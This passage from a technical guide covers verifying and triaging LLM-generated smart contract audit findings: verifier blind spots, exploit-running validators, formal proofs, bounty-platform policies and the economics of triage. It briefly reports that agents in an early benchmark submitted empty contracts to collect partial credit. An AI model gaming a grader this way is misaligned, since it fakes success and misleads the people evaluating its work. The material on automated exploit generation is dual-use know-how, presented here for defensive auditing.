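| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
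| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

If the verifier always accepts some false findings, precision has a ceiling. For example, if Heimdallr's verifier always accepted the same 10% of Sonnet's false alarms, repeated checks could raise precision from 23% to at most about 75%, even if they removed no real bugs. Han also shows that when a verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, adding checks can eventually lower precision as well as recall. These results come from a mathematical model and simulated data, so they do not measure how strongly the errors of real auditing tools are correlated.

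### When the verifier shares the auditor's blind spots

Evidence from other fields suggests that language models are poor judges of their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct the same errors in their own output and in text presented by someone else. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5%, which is roughly the share of correctable errors that models leave uncorrected in their own output. This is a reason to run the verifier in a new session, where it receives the finding as text to review rather than as its own output.

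A new session may not be enough, however. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They worked in new sessions and were not told which model had produced each answer, but they were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. The analysis accounted for differences in the models' leniency and in how hard the errors were to spot.

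A different model could therefore help as the verifier if it is capable enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining two models. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original reviewer. The experiment measured how many errors reviewers found, not how well they rejected false alarms.

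Han recommends testing a verifier on mistakes made by the system it will check. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of the false alarms in a public test set but only 70% of those from the system it checks, and never rejects a real bug. If the system reports 20 real bugs and 200 false alarms, we would expect from the public test that 20 false alarms would remain and precision would be 50%. In practice, 60 would remain and precision would be 25%.

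## Confirming findings by running them

Running an alleged attack provides evidence that does not depend on how a language model reads the code. Blockchains make this easy to repeat, because the same transactions always have the same effect on the same starting state. A program that tests findings in this way, called a validator here, usually works in five steps:

1. Set up a private chain. For a deployed protocol, testing software such as Foundry can copy the real chain as it stood at a chosen moment, including everyone's balances. For an unreleased protocol, the test deploys the contracts itself and makes some deposits.
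2. Write a proof of concept in which an account with no special rights attempts the attack. A language model normally does this.
3. Run the test and record the calls and the changes in balances.
4. Check whether the bug occurred and whether the attacker ended with a profit.
5. If either check fails, revise the test and try again until time runs out.

Both checks matter because, on newer compilers, an attacker can re-enter the withdrawal function from the V2E example without gaining anything. An attacker can also finish a test with more money without using any bug, for example because the test supplied it.

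### How V2E tests a finding

Zhang and colleagues' validator, V2E, covers five bug types: reentrancy, unprotected withdrawals, unprotected self-destruction (anyone can delete the contract), transaction order dependence (an attacker profits by having their transaction run before someone else's) and randomness that an attacker can predict from block data.

V2E first looks for public functions that change the values the suspected function reads, because most attacks prepare the contract with one call and exploit it with another. GPT-4o then writes a test that combines one of these functions with the suspected one. V2E runs the test and applies a rule for the bug type. For reentrancy, the rule requires that a function be called again before its first call finishes. A language model then uses the balance changes, which may involve several kinds of token, to decide whether the attacker profited.

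When a test crashes, V2E traces the failure to a line of source code and asks the model for a correction. When a test runs but confirms nothing, V2E tells the model to make a specific change, such as using a different caller or swapping the order of the attacker's and the victim's transactions. After at most 30 minutes, V2E gives one of three verdicts:

- **Exploitable:** one test both triggered the bug and made a profit.
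- **Non-exploitable:** no test did both, but at least one did one or the other.
- **Manual check:** no test did either.

Zhang and colleagues ran V2E on the 264 SmartBugs contracts described earlier, of which auditors had judged 124 exploitable.

| Bug type | Exploitable bugs confirmed | False alarms dismissed | False alarms confirmed | False alarms left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 34 of 35 | 29 of 57 | 2 | 26 |
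| Transaction order | 44 of 49 | 9 of 32 | 4 | 19 |
| Predictable randomness | 16 of 30 | 26 of 42 | 2 | 14 |
| Unprotected withdrawal | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Unprotected self-destruction | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 102 of 124 | 71 of 140 | 9 | 60 |

V2E confirmed 111 findings, 102 of them correctly, for a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 82.3%. Of the 140 false alarms, it dismissed 71, wrongly confirmed 9, and left 60 for a person to check. It also wrongly dismissed 7 exploitable bugs and left another 15 for a person to check.

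Execution accounts for much of this performance. In a comparison system, language models judged the tests by reading them instead of running them. That system confirmed 43 exploitable bugs and 52 false alarms. Repeated attempts with detailed feedback on failed tests also helped. Without that feedback, V2E confirmed only 37 exploitable bugs. The full system averaged 17.5 minutes and $0.71 per finding.

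### What happens when few findings are real

Almost half of the findings in this experiment were exploitable, but an auditor's raw report on a large project may contain a much smaller share of real bugs. Suppose V2E receives 1,000 findings, of which 5% are real, and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as in the experiment.

| V2E's verdict | Real bugs | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
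| Exploitable | 41 | 61 | 40% |
| Non-exploitable | 3 | 482 | 0.6% |
| Manual check | 6 | 407 | 1.5% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Precision falls from 92% to 40% because V2E wrongly confirms 9 in 140 false alarms, or 6.4%, and there are now 19 false alarms for each real bug. V2E is still useful here because a developer who reads the 102 confirmed findings will see 41 of the 50 bugs. Finding six more would mean checking another 413 findings by hand.

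The 40% is a rough estimate. Nine errors are consistent with an error rate from 3.4% to 11.8%, which would put precision between 27% and 56%. The rate also depends on which false alarms the validator receives. When Zhang and colleagues gave V2E the warnings that Slither had raised on the same contracts, it confirmed 27 of 37 real bugs and only 2 of 192 false alarms. If 5% of findings were real, those rates would give a precision of 79%. With Mythril's warnings, V2E confirmed 28 of 39 real bugs and 3 of 78 false alarms, which would give a precision of 50% under the same assumption.

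(The paper's claim that V2E reduces Slither's "false positive rate" by 76.9% refers to the false discovery rate. It fell by 76.9 percentage points, from 83.8% to 6.9%.)

Filtering findings before validation would improve precision, because a larger share of the findings that reach the validator would be real bugs. About 53% of Heimdallr's findings were correct after its verifier filtered them. At V2E's error rates, validating a list like that would give a precision of about 93%, assuming the remaining false alarms were no harder to dismiss than the ones V2E was tested on.

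V2E would probably leave many more findings for a person to check in a full DeFi project than it did in these contracts. Zhang and colleagues left out contracts that need complicated settings at deployment, and they acknowledge that V2E handles interactions between several tokens poorly. Each test also combines the suspected function with only one other, while an attack on a lending protocol may need several.

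### A failed attack does not show that code is safe

V2E missed some real bugs because it could not write the right test. Some attacks required an exact input that the language model could not calculate. In other cases, the contract checked which account had started the transaction, and V2E's tests always started from the same one.

The agents that Peng and colleagues tested in March 2026 failed to exploit any of 22 fresh bugs, although the best agent had identified 65% of those graded. They spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and others could not put together the loans, token approvals and other steps that the attack needed.

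That experiment was harder than validation in one respect, because nobody told the agents what the bug was, whereas a validator starts with an alleged bug and its location. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier EVMBench experiment in which human hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

Later results are much better than the March figure. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks from nine blockchains and tested whether agents could reproduce 200 of them. Each agent had 30 minutes to work on a copy of the chain from the time of the attack, and was given the bug's type and function as hints. The best, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 43.7% at $2.39 per case.

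This score is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's, capped at 100% for each case and averaged over all cases. An agent that makes half as much as the attacker gets 50% for that case. A profit smaller than the attacker's would often be enough to confirm a bug. Because of the cap, GPT-5.5 must have made some profit in at least 88 of the 200 cases.

The models may have memorised some attacks from their training data, which could have raised these scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on older attacks and 38.8% on those from 2025 onwards, which Huang and colleagues treat as too recent to be in that data. Its detection score fell much further, from 36.3% to 20.9%. Remembering which function was vulnerable may help an agent more with finding a bug than with writing a working attack.

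The newest figures, from October 2026, are higher still. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt past attacks and audit findings as small local protocols and gave each agent an hour per task. Exploitation success rates ranged from 27.9% for Gemma-4-31B-IT to 65.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The experiment included none of the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which might do better.

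However, the agents had internet access and sometimes found published attacks. To make copying harder, the researchers changed what an attacker had to do before reaching the bug, for example by adding a registration step. With these changes, the share of all tasks that agents solved by copying fell from 23.2% to 13.9%. The rebuilt protocols also left out many connections to outside contracts, and those connections were a major obstacle for the agents in March. A validator may therefore succeed less often on a live DeFi protocol.

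Requiring a working attack for every finding still lowers recall. If an auditor finds 80% of the bugs and a validator confirms 65% of those, a report limited to confirmed findings would contain only 52% of the bugs. A developer can avoid this loss by listing confirmed findings first and keeping the rest below them.

The reason a test fails can also help with triage. Two of the EVMBench entries that OpenZeppelin considered impossible to exploit depend on a subtraction wrapping around. A test of either attack would stop at the compiler's check, and a developer could then see that the check applies to every attacker. But if a test fails because the model used the wrong token address, the developer learns nothing about whether the bug is real.

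### When a passing test proves nothing

Testing software such as Foundry gives its users powers that attackers do not have, including setting any account's balance, acting as any account and moving the clock forward. Some of these powers are reasonable substitutes for things an attacker could do. Anyone can wait for a deadline, and an attacker can often borrow money with a flash loan, although the test should then subtract the loan and its fee from the profit. Acting as the owner is not a reasonable substitute unless the finding explains how an attacker would get the owner's powers.

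Three of V2E's nine wrong confirmations came from a mistake of this kind. When a contract rejected the attacker for not being its deployer, V2E let the attacker deploy the contract. Two more came from treating every token as worth one ether, which made ordinary purchases look hugely profitable. The other four came from errors in the language model's analysis.

A test may also pass without attacking anything. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes KASS, a validator in which separate agents plan an attack, write the test and run it. The researchers tried it on 11 contracts from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and judged that it had confirmed 9 of the bugs. The tests for the other two also passed, but neither called the vulnerable function. One only set up some balances and checked that a sum would overflow.

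Agents may learn to write such tests if they get credit for them. An early version of CyberChainBench awarded part of the exploitation score for any test that compiled, and agents submitted empty contracts to collect it. Huang and colleagues then gave credit only for profit.

KASS also confirmed the labelled bug in 98 of 104 SmartBugs contracts. This 94% success rate is higher than V2E's, but every contract was labelled vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure how often KASS confirms false alarms. In the earlier check of 143 SmartBugs contracts, hand-written attacks worked on only 91. If KASS's 104 contracts are among those 143, as seems likely, it confirmed at least seven bugs that people had been unable to exploit. KASS does not require its tests to make a profit, so some of them may show behaviour that harms nobody.

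A good way to check a passing test is to repair the alleged bug and run the same attack again. *Beyond Copying* builds every task as a pair of protocols that differ only in the bug. The attack has to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one. If it succeeds on both, its success does not depend on the alleged bug.

Ordinary transactions must also work on the repaired version, because a function that rejects every call would stop any attack. In CyberChainBench's repair test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also left legitimate transactions working.

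This comparison does not detect an impossible starting state. For example, if the test gives the attacker the owner's account, the attack may well succeed before the repair and fail after it. Someone still has to check that a real attacker could reach the test's starting state.

### Bugs that make no profit

Like the Parity wallet bug, two of the bugs that KASS confirmed harmed users without enriching anyone, so a profit check would not have confirmed them. One let an attacker permanently destroy NFTs, and the other reduced a recipient's token balance to zero. For these bugs, the test needs a different condition:

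| Harm | What the test can check |
|---|---|
| Frozen money | A customer's withdrawal works before the attack but fails after it |
| Destroyed property | The victim loses something, whether or not the attacker gains |
| Takeover of the contract | An outsider can use a function reserved for the owner |
| Accounting error | The contract owes its customers more than it holds |

The profit from some attacks is also hard to measure. In KASS's test of an overflow in the BEC token, the attacker's own balance did not rise, but two other accounts each received an enormous number of new tokens. The attacker could own those accounts, so the profit check has to include every account the attacker controls. CyberChainBench leaves out attacks whose profit its researchers could not calculate, for example because the stolen token had no market price. Nearly all of its cases take a single transaction, so its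 scores are weak evidence about attacks that unfold over days, such as buying up votes to change a protocol's rules.

### Testing rules instead of attacks

An invariant is a rule that should hold whatever users do. For example, a vault should never hold less than it owes its customers. If a fuzzer such as Echidna finds a sequence of calls that breaks the rule, it returns that sequence so a developer can run it again. This works even for bugs that nobody profits from, and it doesn't require a description of the attack in advance.

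Random calls rarely reach a bug that needs several steps in the right order. *EchoFuzz* (Wang, 2026) uses a language model to suggest short call sequences and then direct the fuzzer towards code it has not yet reached. It detected 62% more vulnerabilities than existing methods and found 37 previously unknown ones in real contracts.

Developers usually have to write the invariants themselves. *FLAMES* (2025) trains language models to write them, and its output can go to either a fuzzer or a formal verification tool. A person should still review these invariants, because a model that infers them from faulty code may write invariants that allow the fault, and the fuzzer will then not report it.

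Breaking an invariant proves only that the invariant does not always hold for the code. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) gives the example of a bank contract and the invariant that a withdrawal never changes anyone else's balance. A customer can break it by arranging for a second account to make a deposit while the withdrawal is in progress. The second account's balance rises by the amount deposited, and nobody loses anything. If an auditor reported this as a vulnerability, it would be a false alarm even though the test passed.

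Neuroforger searches for such counterexamples by giving GPT-5 a test with blanks for the contracts, transactions and numbers. GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and Foundry runs the test. If the test breaks the rule, the counterexample is certain. If GPT-5 finds none, Neuroforger returns "true?" because the search may have missed one.

### What a formal proof can add

A failed attack cannot justify dismissing a finding, but a formal proof can, because it covers every input and order of calls that its assumptions allow. If a developer proves that no sequence of calls can make the vault owe more than it holds, any finding that depends on such a shortfall must be false.

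But verification tools can make mistakes. Bartoletti and Lipparini explain that the Certora Prover and SolCMC, a checker built into the Solidity compiler, simplify Solidity's behaviour to keep the calculation manageable. Certora wrongly reported that the bank contract obeyed the rule about other customers' balances. SolCMC gave no verdict with one solver, and with another it gave the correct verdict but no counterexample. Certora can also report violations that start from states the contract could never reach, creating the same kind of false alarm as a badly prepared test.

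Even a valid proof may cover less than its reader assumes. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proof about a token's transfer function that passed the proof checker, a separate audit and a final judge. A comparison with the source code then showed that the proof applied only when the event log was empty at the start. A proof about a lending protocol could have a more serious gap if it assumed the oracle's price was always correct, because it would not rule out price manipulation.

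Proofs have traditionally been too expensive for most projects, but language models can now do much of the work. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) covers major contracts such as the Safe wallet, the lending protocols Morpho Blue and Compound III, and the Uniswap exchanges. Its proofs apply to the compiled bytecode that the blockchain runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The researchers also updated Safe's proof from one version of the contract to the next, using a single session for each step. Developers need to update proofs after every change, because a proof about the old code does not rule out a bug in the new code.

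## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

After filtering and testing, a developer has a list of findings, some much more likely to be real than others. Someone has to decide which ones to check, based on how much a missed bug would cost and how much time there is.

### The threshold for one finding

Checking a finding is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the cost of the check. If p is the probability that the finding is real, L is the loss avoided by catching a real bug now, and c is the cost of checking, this condition is pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

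L is usually smaller than the sum at risk. Suppose a bug would let an attacker take $1 million, and there is a 10% chance that someone exploits it before anybody else reports it. L is then $100,000. If a check takes $100 of an auditor's time, the threshold is $100/$100,000, or 0.1%.

Very noisy tools pass this test. LLM-SmartAudit's precision of about 1% on the Sherlock contests is ten times the threshold. Finding each real bug would cost about $10,000 in checks, a tenth of the loss avoided. But for a bug that would cause a loss of only $1,000, the threshold rises to 10%, so the threshold should depend on severity.

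### When there is too little time

The rule assumes that the developer can always pay for another check. An auditor with 40 hours who spends half an hour on each finding can read only 80. If 400 findings pass the threshold, 320 go unread, and each weak finding in the first 80 takes the place of a better one further down the list. The developer should therefore care most about precision among the first 80.

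Suppose a project has 20 real bugs, and no report describes the same bug twice.

| Report | Findings | Real | Overall precision | Real bugs in the first 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, in random order | 400 | 20 | 5% | 4 |
| Long, well ranked | 400 | 20 | 5% | 16 |
| Short, in random order | 100 | 15 | 15% | 12 |

The short report is three times as precise as the long one, but the well-ranked long report gives this auditor more bugs.

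Reviewers do best to start with the findings that have the highest expected savings (pL) per hour of checking. A 5% chance of preventing a $1 million loss is worth $50,000, ten times as much as a 50% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss. A working proof of concept also moves a finding up the list if it shortens the check, for example from 30 minutes to 10.

Half an hour per report may be optimistic, because Stenberg needed hours or days to assess one. At four hours each, the auditor would have time for only ten. Dedaub's test suggests that a list that short can still be useful, since on average at least 5.6 of an agent's top ten findings were real.

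### How people treat reports that are often wrong

The economic rule also assumes that the reader recognises each real bug in the list. Alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many false alarms, would make that less likely. Suppose a tired auditor reads 80 findings, 16 of them real, and recognises 60% of the real ones, or about 10 bugs. Suppose also that a stricter cut-off shortens the list to 40 findings, 13 of them real, and that a fresher auditor recognises 90% of those, or about 12 bugs. A stricter cut-off could therefore increase the number of bugs caught, although these rates are invented.

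The best recent evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including 396 in which an AI had found the alleged bug. Maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of these 396 reports within 30 days. They also took 0.93 fewer actions on them, such as running a test or asking for information, than on other reports to the same project in the same quarter. Other reports averaged two actions.

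Maintainers closed 160 of the AI-discovered reports within 90 days. In 96 cases they gave no clear verdict, and 71 of those reports had no follow-up comments. Some of the unanswered reports may have described real bugs. Maintainers confirmed a smaller share of AI-discovered reports than of other reports, but they did not reject a significantly larger share.

This pattern is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it. About half of the AI-discovered reports came from reading source code, so users may never have run into the problem. Many of the reports may also have had no person available to answer questions.

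Maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims even in reports of bugs they confirmed, so a reader who dismisses a report at its first mistake would miss some real bugs. Test programs also need checking. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 that were disclosed as AI-written (24%), compared with 5% of the others.

Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs. They reran every test on the latest version, had other colleagues check for misuse of the software, and named a person to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14. The bugs came from fuzzing, which supplies an input that triggers the failure, so reports based only on reading code would probably be accepted less often.

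Polish is no longer a useful sign of a report's quality. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how triage has shifted from spotting obviously flawed reports to working out whether well-structured ones identify actual vulnerabilities. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes maintainers spending hours disproving claims that sound credible.

### What platforms have done about invalid reports

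Bug bounties attract weak reports because senders don't pay to have them checked. If a bounty pays $10,000, a report with a 0.5% chance of being valid is worth an average of $50 to its sender, even if checking it costs the recipient $100. An AI can write hundreds of such reports cheaply.

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes a deposit of perhaps $100. If senders lost the deposit on every invalid report, submitting to this bounty would pay only if the chance of success was above about 1%. Cohen would refund honest mistakes, so the deposit would mainly deter people who send reports without checking them.

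Some programmes have closed or limited submissions instead. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026, after the share of reports it confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Liu and colleagues note that the share had recovered to about 16% by April. Ending the payments may have discouraged weak reports, but AI models were also improving.

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. The company said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Apple capped the number of open reports in August (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

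Such limits can also delay or block real findings. Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026) says that HackerOne, a large bounty platform, received 85,000 valid reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Cosmos Labs, a blockchain developer, has tightened its scoring and now prioritizes researchers it trusts.

Contest platforms have made participants do more of the checking. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* normally require a proof of concept that runs in the project's own test suite for every High or Medium finding in a Solidity contest. Participants with an accuracy score of at least 0.4 are exempt. Code4rena's *Submission limits* also let participants with higher scores submit more findings.

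Code4rena runs an AI auditor called V12 on the code in every contest and publishes V12's findings, typically within the first two days. Code4rena then treats those findings as known issues, so a participant whose tool reports the same issue earns nothing, even when the finding is correct.

Other platforms rely more on penalties. Bugcrowd reviews accounts after ten consecutive invalid reports and permanently bans those it identifies as farming submissions. CodeHawks' *Disqualification criteria* let the contest platform exclude participants who rely too heavily on AI.

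### A check on every code change

An operating point is a choice of settings that gives a particular precision and recall. For a tool that runs on every code change, the developer should choose an operating point with few false alarms, because they interrupt people repeatedly.

Suppose a team makes 50 changes a week, one of which introduces a serious bug, and the tool catches 60% of such bugs. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of the harmless changes, the team gets two or three false alarms a week. If it flags half of the harmless changes, the team gets about 25, which take 12 hours to check.

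When a tool checks each code change, it is sensible to report only high-confidence findings in the code that the change affects and save the others for a later review. Recall matters less here because that review gives the team another chance to find missed bugs. The tool should also store rejected findings, or the same false alarms will return with the next change.

One possible starting point is Heimdallr with Gemini 2.5 Flash and its verifier, which had a recall of 57% and a precision of 68% on the Sherlock contests. Hu and colleagues report a cost of $0.59 per 10,000 lines and a running time of about 16 minutes. Scanning a 10,000-line project after each of the 50 changes would cost about $30 a week.

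### Preparing for a human audit

Before an audit, developers can accept many more false alarms, because they read the report only once and each bug they fix leaves the auditors more time for the difficult ones.

Projects in ScaBench have 18 real bugs on average. On a project with that many, at the rates from the Sherlock contests, Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would report about 27 findings with its verifier, 14 of them real. Without the verifier, it would report about 72, 17 of them real. Reading the longer list would take 36 hours instead of 14.

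Checking the additional 45 findings would cost about $4,500 and uncover two or three real bugs, or roughly $1,800 per bug. If each missed bug would lead to a loss of $100,000, checking them would be worthwhile even if the human auditors would have caught 80% of those bugs anyway. A team with a week to spare should therefore read the longer list, starting with the findings that passed the verifier. A week is modest compared with the audits in Dedaub's test, each of which took two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days, according to Mansouri.

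### Entering a contest or claiming a bounty

A contestant or bounty hunter needs high precision and can tolerate low recall. As Mansouri points out, a bounty hunter can succeed by finding one serious bug in any protocol, while an auditor has to find as many as possible in a particular one.

Heimdallr's developers followed this strategy in the live contest described earlier, where they submitted only one finding, which was accepted. It was a missing input check that could let an attacker use a malicious contract to bypass a restriction on who may call a function.

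One success out of one submission is consistent with an underlying precision from 21% to 100%. If Heimdallr's 131 findings from its three live contests were as accurate as those from the 30 test contests, about 62 of them were wrong. Submitting them all would have left the judges with a lot of checking.

For this use, someone should run a proof of concept and read the argument before submitting. Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub's Security Lab, told Zorz (2026) in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that a person validates every bug report the lab sends to other projects, includes a proof of concept and stays available for questions. He believes this contributes to the lab's 95% fix rate.

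### Scanning deployed contracts in bulk

Someone who scans thousands of deployed contracts needs an almost fully automatic filter, because very few of the contracts will have an exploitable bug. The A1 system in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) reports a bug only if its test attack makes a profit on a copy of the blockchain.

Gervais and Zhou calculate when such scanning pays. They assume that a scan costs $3, that 1 contract in 1,000 is exploitable, and that an attacker and a defender with the same tool each have a 50% chance of getting there first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, V, while the defender receives a bounty of 10%. The expected profit per scan is:

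- **Attacker:** 0.001 × V/2 − $3, which breaks even at V = $6,000.
- **Defender:** 0.001 × 0.1V/2 − $3, which breaks even at V = $60,000.

It takes an average of 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000, to reach one exploitable contract. A $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more scans by an attacker, but the $10,000 bounty would pay for only 3,300 by a defender. This disadvantage applies to outsiders who depend on bounties, but not to developers who scan their own protocol, because they are protecting its full value.

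The formula also assumes that the tool always finds the bug. A1 with its best model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs on past attacks. At that rate, the break-even values rise to about $11,000 and $111,000.

Gervais and Zhou leave out the cost of human triage. The table adds $100 for each false alarm, again under the assumption that the tool finds every bug.

| Harmless contracts wrongly flagged | Precision | Cost per scan | Attacker's break-even | Defender's break-even |
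|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $3 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 1% | 9% | $4 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% | 2% | $8 | $16,000 | $160,000 |

An attacker might avoid the work of triage by relying on a simulation that shows an exploit is profitable, while a defender still has to convince someone that the bug is real.

Triage also takes time, during which an attacker may strike. According to the paper's abstract, the chance of success falls from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week's delay. These ranges are not comparable, because only the second accounts for the chance that the model fails to find an exploit. With that included in both, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5% with immediate detection to 27.0% after a day and 21.0% after a week. The estimates are based on 19 past attacks.

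A real scan in October 2025 had similar economics. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known bugs. The scan cost $3,476 and found two exploitable contracts, or 0.07% of the total. Together, the exploits were worth $3,694, so an attacker would have averaged $109 in profit per exploit. A 10% bounty would have paid a defender only $369.

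Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developer of either contract. An anonymous rescuer saved the money at risk in one, but an attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after GPT-5 found the bug. A defender should therefore check whether anyone can act on the results before paying for a scan.

### Pooling several agents

Pooling means combining several agents' findings and merging duplicates. It raises recall because one agent may catch a bug that another misses. In Dedaub's test, all the agents together found 73% of the serious Solidity bugs, compared with 45% for the typical agent. But pooling also collects every agent's false alarms, which may overlap less than the real findings do.

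Suppose three agents scan a project with 20 bugs. Each finds 9 of them and raises 15 false alarms.

| Agents pooled | Distinct bugs | Distinct false alarms | Recall | Precision | Precision of the added findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 15 | 45% | 38% | |
| Two | 12 | 26 | 60% | 32% | 21% |
| Three | 13 | 36 | 65% | 27% | 9% |

The third agent adds one new bug and ten new false alarms. Checking those 11 findings costs $1,100, which is worthwhile before an audit if the auditor has time, but probably not on every code change. The developer can also put findings reported by two or more agents at the top of the pooled list. Similar models may make the same mistake, so those findings still need to be checked.

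### A trial on past audits

A developer can choose a cut-off by testing the tool on projects that people have already audited:

1. Collect about a dozen past audits of similar protocols, with the code as it stood before the fixes. Prefer unpublished audits or ones that are newer than the model, so that it cannot have memorised the reports.
2. Randomly put half of the projects in a tuning set and half in a test set. Keep each project whole, because its findings may share the same mistake.
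3. Run the tool on the tuning set and save every finding with its confidence score, including those that the verifier rejects.
4. Compare the findings with the audit reports and check the unmatched ones by hand. Record how long each check takes. If there are too many, check a random sample from each range of scores.
5. Choose the cut-off from these results and write it down.
6. Run the tool on the test set with the same settings and cut-off. Measure precision, recall by severity, and hours of triage.

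Suppose the tuning set has six projects with 108 real bugs, and each real finding describes a different bug.

| Confidence score | Findings | Real | Share real | Recall if the cut-off is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 60 | 42 | 70% | 39% |
| 70–89 | 120 | 27 | 23% | 64% |
| 50–69 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 75% |
| Below 50 | 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 79% |

Even the lowest group is above the 0.1% threshold, but checking it would take another 75 hours per project. A developer with 40 hours per project can read 80 findings, so the cut-off is 50. For a check on every code change, the same developer might choose a cut-off of 90.

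The developer should judge the tool by its results on the test set, because a cut-off chosen to suit one set of projects will usually look better on that set than on new ones. If the test set also contains 108 bugs and the tool finds 75% of them, the 95% interval for recall is about 66% to 82%, or wider if the tool's misses cluster in a few projects. Anyone who changes the cut-off after seeing these results needs to test the new one on new projects. A new model or prompt also needs a new trial, since a score of 90 may no longer mean the same thing.
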